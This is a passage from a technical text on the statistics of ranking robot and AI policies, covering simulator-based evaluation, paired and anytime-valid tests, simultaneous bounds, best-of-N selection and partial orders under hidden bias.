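Learned simulators generate video of what a robot would see. Two studies seem to disagree about how well these simulators rank policies from RoboArena, a network that compares robot policies on real hardware. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its simulator's ranking of eight policies closely matched the real leaderboard. *AnyRank* (2026) used a different simulator on seven policies and found a high correlation with real performance when it included one particular policy. Neither the simulator nor 20 real trials per policy ranked the other six well.

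The simulators and scenes differed, so both results may be right. *AnyRank*'s result shows how a single unusual policy can make a ranking look better than it is. Six policies form 15 pairs, and adding an obviously bad one adds six easy pairs. A method that ranked the original six at random but always put the bad one last would get 64% of the 21 pairs right on average. This is another reason to report scores without the known-bad policies.

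Pooling different tasks can have a similar effect. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) built two simulated copies of the same robot workstation, one with their own pipeline, which estimates each object's size, weight and friction, and the other with a simpler method. They work for the company that makes the first pipeline, but an outside company ran and graded the real trials.

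Across two policies and five tasks, the more careful simulated copy had a correlation of 0.90 with the real scores, compared with 0.51 for the simpler one. It also reduced the average error from 17.5 to 7.0 percentage points. But the correlation mixes differences between tasks with differences between policies. A simulator can have a high correlation because stacking blocks is harder than clearing a table, even if it doesn't show which policy is better at either task.

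Even with 20 real trials per policy on each task, it was clear which of the two policies was really better on only two of the five tasks. On those two, the careful simulated copy and the simpler one gave the same rankings, which were correct for moving a cup and wrong for stacking blocks. On the block task, the worse policy scored zero in 13 of its 20 real trials but never in simulation. A simulator that leaves out a common failure can make a policy prone to it look better.

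Verma and colleagues left out mean maximum rank violation because so few of the real orders were settled. They cite a value of 0.018 for *SimFoundry* (2026), which compared five policies on seven tasks. An evaluator can mark unsettled pairs and score only the rest, as long as the rule for calling a pair unsettled is set before anyone sees the bounds.

Small tests also make it hard to say which ranking method is better. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) scored five policies in simulation in two ways and compared each ranking with published results from real robots. One method used the standard score, and the other kept only conditions in which a reference succeeds. Both rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.60 with the real results, which means that two of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. A random order would do at least that well about 12% of the time. The mean maximum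 rank violations were 0.064 and 0.056, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.10, so either method could be better.

A ranking based on many simulated trials may have little real-world evidence behind it. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked six policies using 8,749 human judgements of simulated videos. They checked the order in the real world with three of the policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. The same two policies succeeded and the same one failed in simulation and in the real world. This is encouraging, but it confirms the order of at most two of the 15 pairs, those that compare the failed policy with each successful one.

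### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Real trials are expensive, and simulated ones can be biased. SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, uses a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. The evaluator runs the policy in n real environments and in a simulated copy of each, then in N further simulated environments. The simplest version of the estimate is:

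average score in the N simulations + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs

For example, suppose a policy averages 0.62 in 60 real trials and 0.70 in the matching simulations, so the simulator overestimates the score by 0.08. If the policy averages 0.66 in 700 further simulations, subtracting 0.08 gives a corrected estimate of 0.58. The further simulations show that the 60 environments were slightly easier than usual, and the paired trials correct for the simulator's bias.

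SureSim then puts a confidence interval around the estimate. Badithela and colleagues tested it on a policy that picks up different objects, using 60 paired trials and up to 700 extra simulations. The interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials to get an interval this narrow than would have been needed without simulation.

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. For this policy, the correlation between paired real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a second policy, it was 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position for the second policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation didn't help. Extra simulations eventually stop helping because the small number of paired trials limits how precisely the evaluator can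 estimate the simulator's bias.

Evaluators of bounds should check coverage separately, as Badithela and colleagues did. They treated one simulator setting as "reality" and used 400 held-out environments to estimate the true average. Control variates, a rival method, gave narrow intervals in some of these tests, but its coverage could get worse as the number of simulations grew. SureSim's intervals are proven to contain the true average at the stated rate if the evaluator draws the environments at random from the same population. The experiments only approximated this condition, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones.

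Valid intervals can still rank policies wrongly, because a policy that the simulator predicts well gets a narrower interval. Suppose policy A has a true score of 0.70 and an interval 0.16 wide, while policy B has a true score of 0.71 and an interval 0.187 wide because simulation does not narrow it. If both intervals are centred on the true scores, the lower bounds are 0.620 for A and about 0.617 for B, so A wrongly ranks first. Running both policies in the same real environments and putting an interval around the difference between their scores would avoid this.

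## When is there enough evidence to call one policy safer than another?

An evaluator has enough evidence once a bound on the *difference* between the two policies excludes zero, provided the bound accounts for every other comparison the evaluator made. Comparing separate bounds for each policy usually takes far more data to reach the same conclusion.

### Bounding the difference

Suppose drivers A and B go through the same 1,000 simulated scenarios. Both collide in 30 of them, only A collides in 5, and only B collides in 25.

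| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's collision rate | 3.5% | 2.4% to 4.8% |
| B's collision rate | 5.5% | 4.2% to 7.1% |
| B minus A, treating the runs as unrelated | 2.0 points | 0.2 to 3.8 points |
| B minus A, using the shared scenarios | 2.0 points | 0.9 to 3.1 points |

The separate intervals for A and B overlap, but that is a poor reason to call the comparison unsettled. Checking for overlap compares the highest plausible rate for A with the lowest plausible rate for B, and both are unlikely to be true at once. For two independent and equally precise estimates, requiring that the 95% intervals not overlap is about as strict as requiring a p-value below 0.006 instead of 0.05.

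Separate intervals also don't account for the fact that both drivers face the same scenarios. The 30 scenarios in which both collide don't help determine which driver is safer, but they add uncertainty to both rates. The exact paired test uses only the 30 other scenarios in which only one driver collides. If the drivers were equally safe, each of those collisions would be equally likely to be A's or B's, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen about 0.03% of the time (p ≈ 0.0003).

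The totals alone don't determine how strong the evidence is. If A still had 35 collisions and B 55, but never in the same scenario, the p-value would be just under 0.05. An evaluator should therefore publish all the counts, not only the two rates.

Pairing can't make up for a very small sample. Badithela and colleagues write that robotics researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, and that this is too few. At the rates in this example, a test of 25 shared scenarios would include, on average, fewer than one in which only one driver collides. The paired test needs at least six such scenarios, with the same driver colliding in all of them, to reach p < 0.05.

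When harms vary in size, the evaluator should average the differences between two policies instead of counting how often each did better. *AnyRank*, which presents a method for ranking robot policies, gives an example where counting fails. One policy scores 1 on 70% of tasks and 0 on the rest, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The first wins 70% of head-to-head comparisons, although its average is 0.70 and the other's is 0.85. A ranking based on wins puts the first policy on top, and more data only increases confidence in that wrong order.

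### Knowing the difference without knowing either value

Gaps in the records can cancel when two policies are compared directly, as the shared unknown weight did in the earlier example of overlapping loss ranges. Suppose two software agents both use an export tool on the same 20% of requests, but the agent that produced the records never used it. The evaluator can't estimate either agent's total harm, but can still use the other 80% of requests to estimate the difference in harm between the two.

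*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) tested this idea on agents that choose among simulated office tools. In five runs, the logs contained no uses of certain tools. A new policy departed from the old one only where the logs covered both choices, so the difference between the two policies was identifiable in all five runs, meaning that unlimited records would settle it. However, the confidence bounds were too wide to certify an improvement. Even when a difference is identifiable, the available records may be far too few to settle it.

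### Allowing for the search

The best result among many candidates is usually partly due to luck, as with the 24 language-model configurations discussed earlier. Suppose 20 drivers all have a true collision rate of 5%, and each completes 1,000 runs. The lowest observed rate will typically be about 3.7%, with an ordinary 95% upper limit of about 4.8%, which is below the true rate.

*Simultaneous* bounds hold for every candidate at once with the stated probability. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate equally among the candidates. With 20 drivers, each limit has an error rate of 0.25%, and the best driver's limit rises to about 5.7%.

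*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies simultaneous bounds to a common way of improving a language model's answers. The model writes N answers to each prompt, and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. Each value of N is a different policy, and N = 1 is the ordinary model. A larger N raises the score, but it can lower the true quality if the scoring model makes mistakes.

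The evaluator has one logged answer per prompt, with its true reward, and can request more unlabelled answers from the model. Importance weights normally require the probability of each answer, which many commercial models don't provide. Here the weight depends only on how the logged answer's score compares with the scores of fresh answers. If a share F of fresh answers scores lower and there are no ties, the weight is N × Fᴺ⁻¹. With N = 8, a top-scoring answer has a weight of 8 and a median one about 0.06.

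For each N, Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the improvement over N = 1 on the same prompts. They use a bootstrap to find a margin that covers the largest error across all values of N, then subtract it from each estimate to get a lower bound. They choose the N with the highest bound, or keep N = 1 if no bound is positive.

The hardest test used school maths problems and a model for which N = 1 was already best, so any change did harm, which here means it lowered accuracy. The table shows how often each method chose a worse policy in 100 repetitions.

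| Estimator | Highest estimate | Highest simultaneous lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 77% | 1% |
| Doubly robust | 73% | 14% |

The bounds helped a great deal, but the doubly robust version's 14% harm rate is well above the 5% error rate the bounds were designed for. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and the effective sample shrinks quickly as N grows. At N = 256, the 3,973 prompts carried about as much information as 25. Adding N = 512, a candidate with almost no usable data, raised the harm rate from 14% to 33%.

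Caution also reduced the gains when the scoring model was better. Larger values of N did help in that case, and no method did harm, but choosing by the highest importance-weighted estimate gained 2.57 percentage points of accuracy, while choosing by the lower bound gained only 0.38. Ranking by the lower bound also favours small values of N, because their bounds have less slack. In a synthetic test where N = 8 was best, it typically chose 4, although it lost little as a result.

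A different design uses the bounds only to decide which policies are acceptable, then picks the acceptable policy with the best estimate. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,949 candidate policies for deciding which users a company should send text messages to. The company would keep its current policy unless a new one improved user retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%.

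A Bonferroni correction for all those policies and both outcomes would reduce a 10% error rate to about 0.0017% per bound. The usual alternative is to choose a policy on part of the data and test it on the rest, but a policy that looks good on one part often fails on the other. SNPL instead adds random noise to each policy's lower bound and to the passing threshold, then shortlists the policies that pass. The noise prevents any single record from affecting the shortlist much, which limits how much the selection can depend on chance patterns. The final bounds therefore need only a modest correction for the search, which, with the settings in these tests, reduces the 10% error rate to about 8%, shared among the bounds for the shortlist.

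With about 12,000 records and bounds that are valid at any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable new policy in 99.3% of simulations, while the other methods did so in at most 34%. None of the policies SNPL returned broke a limit, although Cho and colleagues had to judge this against estimated values. SNPL's advantage depends on having many candidates and weak evidence. In a synthetic test with 2,500 candidates and stronger signals, Bonferroni found an acceptable policy 54% of the time and SNPL 20%.

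Small samples can also make approximate guarantees unreliable. When one data-splitting method had 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the policies it returned broke a limit, compared with a target of 10%.

### Testing until the answer is clear

Evaluators often check results as they come in and stop once the difference seems clear. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way, because checking for p < 0.05 at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%.

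An *anytime-valid* test limits the chance of ever getting a false result, however often the evaluator looks. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that B is no more dangerous than A. The evaluator starts with 1 point. Each time exactly one driver collides, the evaluator stakes half the current total on B, which multiplies the total by 1.5 if B collided and by 0.5 if A did. If the claim is true, the bets don't increase the total on average, and it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

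In the example with 25 collisions by B alone and 5 by A alone, the total ends at about 789. If the collisions arrived in a steady five-to-one pattern, the total would pass 20 after 11 to 16 of the 30 collisions, so the evaluator could stop about halfway through.

AnyRank uses a more general anytime-valid test for every pair of policies. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction would give each pair a small fixed share of the allowed error. AnyRank instead passes a pair's share to the undecided pairs once that pair is settled. With three policies, equal starting shares and a total allowance of 30%, the share per undecided pair rises from 10% to 15% after the first pair is settled, and to 30% after the second. AnyRank also directs new trials towards policies in undecided pairs.

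The evaluator can use prior beliefs, such as simulator results, to give larger starting shares to pairs that look easy to separate. The evaluator has to fix these shares before testing starts, so that a bad prior wastes trials but doesn't raise the error rate. In a towel-folding test, the prior reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195, even though the simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with real performance.

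Passing on the error allowance had a larger effect. With four policies from the RoboArena benchmark, AnyRank needed about half as many hardware trials as a sequential Bonferroni method to rank every pair. With synthetic data on five policies, it produced a full ranking after about 1,000 evaluations. Another method, which ranked policies only when their intervals didn't overlap, produced one in only 60% of repetitions, even after 2,000 evaluations. That method also used head-to-head wins and didn't choose its trials adaptively, so the separate intervals explain only part of the difference.

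RoboArena's leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model, which converts head-to-head preferences into scores and always ranks every policy. Its ranking of the seven policies changed as more data came in. After 5,106 evaluations, AnyRank had separated the two worst policies from each other and from the other five, but had not ranked those five against each other. This reflects how close the five were, with average scores between 0.40 and 0.46.

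### Leaving some pairs unranked

A *partial order* ranks some pairs and leaves others open. If the evaluator has shown that A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C, and concluding this adds no further risk of error. An open pair is not a tie, because A and C can be ranked even when neither can be ranked against B. For example, with all the RoboArena data, AnyRank could not separate the second-best policy from either the best or the fifth-best, but it did rank the best above the fifth-best.

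Zhang, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting and Ranking Individualized Treatment Rules with Unmeasured Confounding*, developed partial orders for cases in which some pairs of rules can't be ranked even with more data. They compare rules for deciding which patients to treat, using records of patients who were not randomly assigned to treatment. The treated and untreated patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

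Their method assumes a limit, Γ, on this hidden bias. If two people look the same in the records, the odds that one of them gets the treatment are at most Γ times the odds for the other. At Γ = 1, assignment within matched pairs is effectively random. At Γ = 2, one person in a pair can have up to a two-thirds chance of being the one treated. The method ranks one rule above another only if it is better under every pattern of bias that Γ allows.

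Suppose the 1,000 comparisons in the driving example were matched drives on real roads instead of identical simulated scenarios, and B may have been sent on the more dangerous ones. At Γ = 2, two equally safe drivers could produce a split of 20 to 10 on average, but a split of 25 to 5 or worse for B would happen only about 3.5% of the time. At Γ = 2.5 it would happen about 10% of the time, so the evidence would be too weak to rank the drivers.

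Zhang and colleagues' main example uses 1,560 matched pairs from a malaria programme in Nigeria in the 1970s. It compares six rules, which treat the youngest 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of people. The table lists the rules that no other rule was shown to beat, allowing a 10% error rate.

| Γ | Rules not shown to be worse than another |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.3 | Treat 60%, 80% or 100% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | Treat 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% |
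| 3 to 4 | Treat any group from 20% to 100% |
| 6 | All six, including treating nobody |

If there is no hidden bias, treating only the youngest 20% or 40% is probably not the best choice. But those are the only two rules that still beat treating nobody at Γ = 4, because the treatment helped young children most. So the rule with the highest estimated benefit may not be the one most certain to be an improvement.

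Zhang and colleagues also order rules using bounds on the differences between their values, because a rule compared with itself has a difference of exactly zero, however uncertain its value is.

*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) reports simulations in which the bounds stayed valid as hidden bias increased, but became wider. The performance of methods that assume no hidden bias fell sharply.

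### Choosing before the ranking is settled

Someone still has to decide which policy to run. Declining to choose, like the "No Fair Comparison" result in off-policy selection, leaves the current policy in place, which has its own harms. If B is the current driver in the example, every 1,000 drives before a switch to A lead to about 20 collisions that A would have avoided.

A partial order rules out the policies known to be worse, even though it doesn't always produce a decision. When it leaves two policies unranked, the reason they are unranked suggests what to do next.

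| Why the pair is open | Would more of the same data help? | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | Yes | Keep the current policy and run both in the same scenarios |
| The logs don't cover situations where the policies differ | No | Test those situations, or make the candidate copy the current policy there |
| Hidden bias in who or what each policy handled | No | Assign cases at random in a limited release |
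| People disagree about which harms matter most | No | Have those responsible set the weights before seeing the ranking |
| The possible harm is rare and severe | Only in impractical amounts | Exclude the situations where it could happen, and don't use a release as the test |
| The difference is certainly small | Not needed | Choose on cost, speed or ease of monitoring |

Keeping the current policy by default makes sense when that policy has an acceptable record. It is much harder to defend when the policy is known to do serious harm, because a weak test will usually leave it in place. In Cho and colleagues' study with about 12,000 records, the methods other than SNPL kept the old policy in at least two-thirds of simulations, even though better policies existed. When the current policy is known to do serious harm, the evaluator could require proof only that the candidate is not worse by more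 than a small margin. If neither policy is acceptable, the evaluator can stop using both.

For the last row of the table, the evaluator has to choose the margin in advance and show that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. A non-significant result isn't enough, since 25 runs would produce one for almost any pair of drivers.

A limited release can supply random assignment and realistic conditions, but it exposes real people to the harm under study. It suits harms that are fairly common, quick to notice and possible to reverse. An anytime-valid test lets the deployer end the release as soon as the candidate looks worse. A small release gives little protection against rare harms because, like the small benchmarks discussed earlier, it will probably end without a failure.
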